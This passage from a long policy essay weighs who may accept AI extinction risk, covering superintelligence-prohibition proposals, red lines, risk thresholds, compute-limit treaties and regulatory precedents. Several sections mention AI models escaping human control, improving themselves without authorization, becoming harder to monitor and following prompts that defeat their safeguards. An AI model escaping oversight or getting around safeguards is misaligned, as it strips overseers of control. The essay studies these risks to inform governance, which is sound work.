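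Sunstein's objection therefore defeats maximin and literal bans on possible harm, but not a rule with a limit and a way to compare risks. It also shows how a developer could exploit a precautionary rule, by describing a disaster that only its model would prevent and claiming that caution requires releasing it. That disaster should count only if it meets the same standard of evidence as the danger from the model and the developer can explain why a less dangerous tool couldn't prevent it. A specialised system for designing vaccines, for example, might stop an epidemic without creating a general agent that could escape control.

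### Two conditions for building superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories range from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would end only when most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it.

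Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and signatory, says the proposal isn't a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures. He is right that the restriction could end, but the proposal doesn't say how to measure either condition or who decides when developers have met them. If nine in ten specialists were satisfied and the tenth still predicted extinction, people would disagree about whether that was a consensus. Scientists can also agree and be wrong, as the reviewers of the Brookhaven collider were about what the cosmic-ray argument for its safety proved.

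The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because a person can want regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first. An American majority also can't speak for people in the other countries that would share the danger.

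In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI present a much more detailed version, a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They suggest that governments might end the halt once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology. Development would then resume in a single project under worldwide monitoring.

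A record of solved problems is better evidence than agreement alone. But such a record may be hard to build during a halt, because researchers could study only existing, weaker models, and Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system can be examined. Scher and colleagues could answer that researchers have plenty to do first. Developers still can't reliably stop today's models from lying to users or following prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, and failing at these easier problems is a reason not to attempt the harder one.

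### Red lines

A red line prohibits a particular use or behaviour of AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society organised it, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. The organisers describe red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to allow "under any circumstances", so in principle nothing would lift them.

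Their examples are less absolute. One would forbid AI systems that copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". Another would forbid systems that people couldn't immediately shut down after losing control of them. The organisers endorse no particular example and leave the exact wording to scientists and diplomats. The wording matters because, if any laboratory director could authorise a model to improve itself, the first red line would amount to ordinary risk acceptance, requiring only a signature.

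The organisers also count some company rules as early red lines, including OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical cyber level until it had specified adequate safeguards. When GPT-6 Astra reached that level, OpenAI itself judged its safeguards good enough. Under a treaty, someone other than the developer would make that judgement. The organisers suggest that an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities could verify compliance, and national regulators could license advanced systems and punish violations.

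Red lines suit some dangers better than others. Governments can forbid an AI system from launching nuclear weapons, as the American and Chinese leaders have already agreed in principle, and everyone understands what a violation would be. "Loss of control" is much harder to write into a treaty, because a model might become capable of escaping control some time before anyone noticed.

### Intolerable-risk thresholds

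At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley propose ways to set these thresholds. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err towards safety, because waiting for better data could mean acting after the harm.

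They rely mainly on a margin of safety. If a model with a human expert's knowledge of biological weapons would be intolerable, they suggest setting the threshold at perhaps halfway to that level, especially for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. When test results are uncertain, they let developers check either whether their best estimate is below the threshold or, more cautiously, whether the upper end of the plausible range is.

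The second reading can reverse a decision. Suppose the threshold is a 20-point rise in novices' chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. A trial finds a rise of 12 points, with a plausible range from 2 to 22. The best estimate is below the threshold, but the upper end of the range is above it. With four times as many participants, the range would be about half as wide. If the best estimate stayed at 12, the range would run from 7 to 17, and the model would pass. Better evidence can therefore lift the restriction even if the model doesn't change.

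Stronger safeguards can lift it in other cases, but Raman and colleagues think some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because attackers can usually get around them. A developer could then satisfy the threshold only by showing that the underlying model lacked the dangerous ability. Raman and colleagues also warn against judging each new model only against those already available. If every release could raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, ten releases would raise it to about 2.6 times its original level.

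The Berkeley definition of intolerable risk is broad enough to cover discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption, as well as weapons and loss of human oversight. The first three can be serious harms, but people can usually correct them, so the case for stopping before there is proof is weaker. The researchers partly allow for this by suggesting limits on particular uses, rather than a halt to development, for risks such as misinformation.

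*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers shouldn't set the thresholds alone, just as governments don't let food and drug manufacturers be the only judges of their products' safety. It calls for governments, universities and civil society groups to help set the thresholds and monitor how close models come to them. It doesn't regard industry bodies funded almost entirely by the leading developers as independent.

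### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

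Greater confidence in safety, security and alignment methods would raise the limits, as would growth in people's own capabilities. The proposed criteria for the first threshold are based on whether people can monitor a model, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Altman expects monitoring and alignment to be the immediate constraints, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. After that, he thinks society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

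OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction. The measure is precise, but it may be a poor basis for a safety limit. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could use such techniques to make a model considerably more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

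The education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes, 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*). He is right that it sets no final ceiling, but a threshold that a developer can't pass without evidence is still a limit. OpenAI would have to stop at one if it could not show that people could monitor the next model. How strict the limit is depends on who examines the evidence. If OpenAI's own confidence were enough, the proposal would differ little from the company's present framework. An independent regulator with the power to refuse approval would make it a strong precautionary rule.

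### What a delay would cost

Each of these restrictions could delay something valuable. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 1.2 billion over a 20-year halt. If superintelligence could have prevented half of them, the halt would result in roughly 600 million additional deaths. A 10% risk of extinction, the figure Scher and colleagues use to argue for a halt, comes to 800 million expected deaths among people alive today. On these assumptions, the halt would prevent more deaths than it caused if it removed the whole risk, but not if it removed only half. Counting future generations would favour the halt far more strongly.

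Supporters can reply that a restriction need not stop most useful work. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Several signatories of the superintelligence statement also want AI tools for medicine and energy. Allowing such work would reduce the benefits lost to a halt, but nobody knows by how much, because some discoveries may need the general abilities that the treaty would freeze.

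How long the restriction lasts matters more than what it exempts. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the treaty to permit a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. This uncertainty is a good reason to tie the end of the halt to evidence instead of a date, provided that researchers could realistically produce that evidence. If they couldn't, the halt would become a permanent ban that governments never decided to adopt.

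### Whether anyone could enforce it

A precautionary rule that binds only cautious developers may do little good. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but no one enforced the rule elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

They reply that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from few suppliers and are hard to hide. The treaty would prohibit any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations, less than developers used for several models available in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would visit the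 facilities, and intelligence agencies would search for secret ones.

Limits on computing power weaken as training methods improve. The number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research. The drafters dislike this but see no alternative, and they think verification is feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Catching a few researchers who share ideas in private would still be much harder than finding a data centre.

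Arms control provides some encouragement. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that inspectors have overseen the destruction of all the chemical weapons that governments declared under the 1997 convention, more than 72,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons make the comparison harder, because a secret AI project might need to succeed only once. The draft treaty would have governments respond to such a project with diplomacy, then sanctions, and, if those failed, any other means they had to disrupt it.

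Those powers include tracking researchers and centralising control over computing, so they could also serve a repressive government. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider it smaller than the risk of letting a handful of people control the first superintelligence. They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign such a treaty. Under the treaty, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the halt and could change its terms.

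## Who may accept a risk that falls on everyone?

On such a council, two governments would choose a level of risk for nearly 200 countries. A company that relies on its own safety framework makes that choice for eight billion people without a public mandate. Under any method, someone has to choose the limit, and someone has to judge whether a release meets it.

### What a company can authorise

A chief executive who accepts a risk uses authority that other people delegated. Investors put up the money and elect directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and employees agree to follow reasonable instructions. This gives the chief executive authority over the company's money, property and working time, but not over the lives of people outside the company, because the investors never had a right to endanger those people and so couldn't pass one on. Having a more senior person sign makes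 it clearer who answers for the decision, but even the full board has no right to endanger outsiders.

A public-spirited mission doesn't give a company the right to accept a risk for everyone either. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* describes the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but the people it hopes to benefit didn't appoint it to act for them.

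Companies expose strangers to risk every day without asking them. A large delivery firm can be almost certain that one of its vans will eventually kill a pedestrian. It is still allowed to operate because it follows public rules on driving licences, speed limits, vehicle inspections and insurance, which legislators made for everyone and voters can change. An AI developer might reply that legislators also know about the dangers of frontier AI and have chosen not to forbid it. This reply has some merit, since people in a free country may generally do what the law doesn't prohibit. But legislators are still debating what the rules should be, and some people inside the companies think the present ones fall short. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that frameworks like his company's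 could eventually have to become mandatory standards involving auditors, governments or international bodies.

### Why individual consent doesn't work

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump the gap in an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so the driver asks the passengers first, and they refuse. Sam Altman, by contrast, has asked very few, if any, of the people whose lives a new model might endanger.

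Under the rule of informed consent, a doctor explains the risks of an operation and the patient may refuse it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that this rule doesn't work for projects that affect a great many people, because a single refusal would stop the project. The same rule would have stopped the railways and the electricity grid. If only one person in a million worldwide objected to a new AI model, there would still be 8,000 vetoes.

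The alternative is to let the project go ahead over some people's objections. Häggström reports that Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Nobody can move away from an engineered pandemic or a superintelligence, as a person might try to move away from a chemical plant.

Hansson's dilemma applies however small the risk is, so it can't help anyone tell a reckless project from a reasonable one. It rules out individual consent as the test for any worldwide project, so anyone who still wants to respect the people affected needs another test.

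### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) from the presumption that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk. He argues that this right may be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Driving is a fairly good example because each driver endangers the others, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel and receive goods, and the same traffic laws apply to all.

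Frontier AI currently fits this pattern badly. Most people don't impose a comparable risk on AI developers, so they would have to receive benefits in exchange for the risk they bear. These could be large. A cure for malaria would matter more to a farmer in Malawi than to a shareholder in California, who is unlikely to catch it. But under Hansson's test, the developer would have to show that the farmer could expect to receive the cure, and that the arrangement was fair as well as beneficial. It might not be fair if the farmer gained a little while the shareholder made an enormous profit.

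A company could also pay people for bearing the risk. It would have to pay in advance, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million risk would cost only $10 a person, but a 1% risk would cost $100,000 a person, or $800 trillion worldwide, which no company or government could raise. Using lower values of life for poorer countries would reduce the total, but it would pay the poorest people the least for the same risk.

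Paying people would still not mean they had consented, since anyone who refused the money would face the danger anyway. But it would make the exchange fairer and force the company to compare its expected profits with the cost of compensating everyone it endangers. If the company found that cost too high, it would have some reason to doubt that its project was worth the risk.

### Before or after the outcome

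Contractualism, a theory most closely associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also asks whether an action is fair to each person. Roughly, an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one by one rather than adding them up, so a million people's small conveniences can't outweigh one person's death.

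They disagree about when to measure a complaint. Suppose a city of ten million people builds motorways that make life easier for everyone but give each resident a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a crash each year. About ten residents will die every year, and nobody knows which ten.

Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, defends judging a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Each resident can then complain only about a one-in-a-million chance of death, which the convenience of the motorways may well outweigh. Sophia Reibetanz (1998), in *Contractualism and Aggregation*, argues that if we know a principle will harm somebody, we should count that person's complaint in full, even if we don't yet know who that person is. On her view the motorways are hard to justify, because no resident's convenience matters as much as another's life.

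Counting the ten victims' complaints in full takes their deaths seriously, but it could mean forbidding most transport and construction. Judging each person's prospects before the harm occurs avoids this problem, but the ten deaths then count for very little merely because nobody can name the victims yet.

The disagreement matters less when the risk is human extinction. In the city, some people will almost certainly die while the rest benefit, whereas a gamble with extinction ends with everyone alive or everyone dead. If the risk is 1%, nobody knows that anyone will be harmed, so Reibetanz's reason for counting a complaint in full doesn't apply. Both sides would compare each person's 1% chance of death with what that person stands to gain. The strongest complaints would come from people who could expect to gain little from AI, and a developer would have to justify the risk to each of them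 instead of pointing to the average benefit.

Contractualism has a weakness here. If different people's complaints can't be added together, a 1% chance of killing everyone is no worse than a 1% chance of killing one person for the same benefit, even though the first risk carries 80 million expected deaths. A plausible account of risk has to give some weight to expected deaths, as expected value does, and some to the people who bear the risk and gain nothing.

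### Consent by vote

Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent from the population as a whole. He thinks this would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters well informed about it. Writing in August 2025, he saw neither. Even if the companies avoid catastrophe and their plans succeed, he expects them to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he considers it unjust to do that without asking people first.

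A vote reduces Hansson's problem but doesn't remove it. If 51% of voters approve a release, the other 49% bear the risk without having agreed to it. They still had an equal say, and in ordinary politics they can try to reverse the decision at the next election. But another election can't undo an irreversible failure. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority, as many countries do for constitutional changes. However, a two-thirds rule would let just over a third of voters block a model that the rest hoped would cure their diseases.

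Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to help choose which catastrophic risks to take. They define democracy as a diverse population having equal power, deliberating, and then combining its preferences, for example by voting. They suggest putting policies to citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question together before making recommendations. Assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching changes to laws and incentives. Cremer and Kemp also report that people often become more concerned and more willing to act after deliberating.

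One of their arguments is that democracies make better decisions. They cite a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers did better than a less diverse group whose members were individually more accurate. The model behind that result assumes that everyone who sees two solutions agrees on which is better. People deciding how much extinction risk to accept may agree on all the facts and still disagree about which limit is better. Diversity could help them notice a neglected danger, but the result doesn't show that they would choose the right limit.

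Cremer and Kemp also argue that voters restrain extreme plans because voters would suffer the consequences. They cite surveys that found little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. Critics reply that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and scientific reviews of the approved crops support the critics about those crops. But people who wrongly reject a new crop can change their minds later, after losing some harvests, whereas mistaken confidence about superintelligence might be impossible to correct.

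### What polls reveal about the public's tolerance

Polls give some idea of how the public might vote. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation. 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. In a later poll by the Future of Life Institute, only 5% of Americans supported unregulated development. Both sponsors wanted results like these, but the margins are so wide that biased wording probably doesn't fully explain them.

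The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. These results weaken the companies' claim to decide for everyone, but they don't give the government a much stronger one.

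None of these results shows how much risk people would accept. Somebody who wants slower development might accept a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe or refuse one in a billion. To find out, a pollster would have to specify the benefit, the harm, the period and the alternative. A 1% risk taken once is very different from a 1% risk every year, and people might accept a higher risk in either case if refusing meant losing a cure for cancer. Respondents may also give much the same answer to one in 10,000 as to one in a million, because few people can intuitively grasp the difference. Cremer and Kemp note that answers about human extinction depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions.

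A citizens' assembly could deal with some of these problems by letting its members question experts and reconsider their views. Organizers could ask members to compare a proposed limit with risks they already accept, and to explain their reasons. The members' answer would be better evidence of what people would accept on reflection than a single percentage from a telephone poll, though a few hundred participants would still be speaking for everyone else.

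### How other industries moved the decision outside the firm

Other dangerous industries don't leave the level of acceptable risk to the companies that profit from it. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In all four, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, companies have to demonstrate that they meet the requirements, and outside inspectors check that they do. In nuclear power, a company needs a licence to build, run or close a plant, and the regulator can withdraw it.

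The US Federal Aviation Administration limits each kind of catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely, to one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one per 114,155 years of continuous flight. Regulators derived the limit from accident records. Planes had suffered about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that a plane had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours.

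One of the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of dying in an accident. If one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the added risk can be at most about one in two million a year. The commission also uses limits that engineers can check more directly, which Behrens and Özcan give as one in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious core damage and one in a million for a large release of radioactivity. France, also a democracy with long experience of nuclear power, uses a core damage limit ten times stricter.

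Britain's limits came from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inspector who led it recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which it did in 1988. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other industries. It divides risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable. A risk below about one in a million is broadly acceptable.

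Between those levels, a company may proceed only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), with every precaution in place except those whose cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE deliberately calls such a risk tolerable rather than acceptable. People put up with it for the benefits, provided that somebody is controlling it properly and keeps looking for ways to reduce it. The operator has to justify each precaution it leaves out, so a signature on a risk register would not be enough. Behrens and Özcan explain that the nuclear regulator then judges each case separately.

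### Why these limits don't transfer to extinction

These limits become much weaker if someone applies the same probabilities to a disaster that kills everyone.

| Existing limit | Who set it | Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year if the event killed eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of catastrophic aircraft failure | Federal Aviation Administration | About one in 114,000, for one plane in continuous flight | 70,000 |
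| A nearby resident's death in a reactor accident | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About one in two million | 4,000 |
| Death of a member of the public from an industrial activity | HSE | One in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| An industrial accident that kills 50 people | HSE | One in 5,000 | 1.6 million |

No regulator considered the last column when it set its limit. A developer that promised to be "as safe as aviation" could therefore be promising very little, unless it also accounted for the difference between losing one aircraft and losing everyone.

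HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people gives a way to make this allowance. HSE treats such an accident as intolerable if it is likelier than one in 5,000 a year at a single major industrial site. Multiplying 50 deaths by one in 5,000 gives 0.01 expected deaths a year, or one a century. If the permitted probability falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, this expected total stays the same. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be:

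0.01/8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²

This is about one in a trillion a year, far outside the range HSE intended the criterion to cover, and HSE has never proposed it for AI. Nobody could show that a frontier model met it because, as with the colliders, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument would be far larger.

The limit also depends on the choice of inverse proportion. Dutch guidelines for industrial sites make the permitted probability fall with the square of the number of deaths, because society finds one large disaster worse than many small accidents. Starting from HSE's figure, this rule would give a limit of about 10⁻²⁰ a year. But AI might benefit the whole world, while a chemical plant mainly benefits one region, so a larger allowance for AI seems fair.

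The mismatch is greatest between HSE's limits for individuals and its limit for large accidents. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. The individual limit would therefore permit a one in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, 80 million times the chance implied by the accident limit. At an ordinary industrial site the two limits can work together, because one protects the people living nearest and the other prevents a single accident from killing too many people. For extinction they are so far apart that someone has to make a new decision about which concern should govern.

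Even a limit a million times looser than one in 800 billion would be one in 800,000 a year. Christiano's estimate of 4% for the coming year is 32,000 times higher than that. Anyone defending a risk of this size can't rely on the precedent of the older industries and would have to argue that AI deserves an exception.

### Who could decide for AI

Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance for AI risk through "democratically legitimate processes". Until then, they want each developer to state its own tolerance, consult the public and justify any departure from the norms of other industries. They point out that a developer that states no tolerance has still chosen one through its safeguards, but outsiders can't see what it is. Their interim arrangement would let outsiders see the tolerance, but the company would still choose it.

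OpenAI appeared to agree in September 2026 that the decision was not its alone. It was discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that whether and how to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". Business Today quotes the same sentence from the standards proposal OpenAI published two weeks later.

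To help inform the choices, OpenAI published measurements of how far AI agents had taken over its research, and called for a law requiring every developer to publicly track its progress towards self-improvement. But it didn't specify what would count as a democratic choice or what it would do if the public refused. In the same post, it reported strong progress towards building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also promised to slow or stop whenever it found a risk unacceptable, which leaves that judgement with the company.

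OpenAI's standards proposal is weaker than the phrase "democratic choices" might suggest. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the standards would not be licences, compulsory reviews or approval requirements, and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI compares this with aviation, where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. But aviation regulators use that authority to approve each new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, so the comparison would support licensing at least as well as it supports voluntary standards.

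A licensing regulator could refuse a release before any harm occurred and require the developer to prove its case, but it would need a published limit and enough experts to apply it. Events in the United States in June 2026 show what can happen without them. President Trump signed an executive order creating a testing programme that was officially voluntary. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it worked as compulsory licensing. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request.

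Ball's main complaint is that nobody knew the requirements for approval, including the officials who gave it. He also doubts that those officials had the expertise to write good requirements. The administration had dismissed the new head of the government's AI testing centre within a few days, and much of the centre's staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work. Ball predicted that officials would refuse every release until they had a standard. OpenAI released the more capable Astra to the public in September, so the refusals did not continue indefinitely. But his criticism would apply equally to a regulator that approved releases without knowing why, because public control over a risk requires criteria that the public can see.

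Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise. They would take part of the release decision away from the company only if they could refuse a release as well as publish findings. Their independence would depend on who chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the top ratings proved worthless. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all developers. Even excellent evaluators could establish only whether a model met a limit, and their skill at measuring a risk wouldn't entitle them to decide how much of it other people should bear.

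Legislatures have a better claim to choose the limit, because voters elect legislators and can see how they voted. But legislatures are too slow and too inexpert to judge every model, so they would have to delegate decisions about individual releases to a regulator. OpenAI said in a June 2026 policy agenda that it wants Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models and to override state laws on the same risks. A single national rule would be simpler to follow, but a weak one would stop California or New York from setting a stricter limit for its residents.

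Legislators often act only after a disaster. Behrens and Özcan cite the US federal government, which introduced dam safety rules in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed. For an irreversible AI catastrophe, legislators would have to set the limit beforehand, based on warnings, near misses and smaller accidents.

### Whether states would be more careful

Moving the decision to governments could also increase the risk. Governments built the nuclear arsenals, and the Trinity test went ahead in secret, without a public vote on whether to risk igniting the atmosphere. Cremer and Kemp themselves describe how the nuclear threat made American government less democratic by greatly increasing secrecy and giving the president alone the power to launch an attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency powers, even after the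 researchers accounted for severity. Officials who thought they were in a race with China might accept a danger that a company's lawyers would refuse.

This is a strong objection to replacing the company's decision with the government's, but a weaker one to requiring both to approve. Suppose a company would approve half of all dangerous models and a regulator would approve a fifth. If their mistakes were independent, a tenth of dangerous models would get past both. In practice more would, because the company and the regulator would rely on the same tests and face the same political pressure. The company might also become less careful once it had a regulator to blame. But as long as neither becomes less careful, requiring both approvals can only reduce the number of dangerous releases.

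The arrangement fails if the government pushes the company to proceed. A government that wants a model for its armed forces is a customer as well as a regulator. The United States faced a similar conflict in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and moved regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI regulator would need the same separation from the departments that buy AI and compete with other countries over it. Its leaders would also need enough protection from dismissal to refuse a project the president wanted.

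### People who have no vote

Even a fair American decision would leave out most of the people at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so its voters can't consent for the other 96%. Foreign governments could speak for some of them through an international body. In its policy document calling for global standards, OpenAI also supports compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

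Nuclear regulation offers a partial model. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets safety standards and inspects facilities, but Behrens and Özcan note that many of its standards are not legally binding and that national regulators issue the licences. An AI body that worked this way could spread good methods and still fail to stop a government determined to proceed.

A stronger body would face Hansson's dilemma again, but among countries. If every government had a veto, one refusal could stop a project that would help billions of people. If a majority could approve it, some countries would be exposed to a risk of extinction that they had voted against. Counting votes by population would give India and China more than a third of the total, while one vote per country would give Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people the same weight as more than a billion in India. Many governments also don't answer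 to their people, so their agreement would be poor evidence that those people had consented.

Despite these difficulties, a government that consults other countries, publishes its reasons and gives foreign lives the same weight as domestic ones does more to justify its decision to foreigners than a company that consults nobody. It would still be imposing the risk on them, so it ought to accept less risk than its own citizens would choose for themselves.

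Future people can't vote. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations and advises public bodies, but can't veto their decisions. Such a representative could at least make legislators discuss losses that would come after the next election. The representative would have to guess what future people would want, and some of them might wish that their ancestors had built powerful AI sooner.

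If people today wrongly refuse a release, later generations can still reconsider with better evidence, although the patients whom the model might have saved will be dead. Nobody can reconsider after people wrongly accept a risk of extinction or permanent loss of control and the disaster happens. A legislature that takes both later generations and current patients seriously would need to set a stricter limit on the risk of irreversible harm than its present voters might choose for themselves, and to explain to people who are already ill why it had not accepted more risk.
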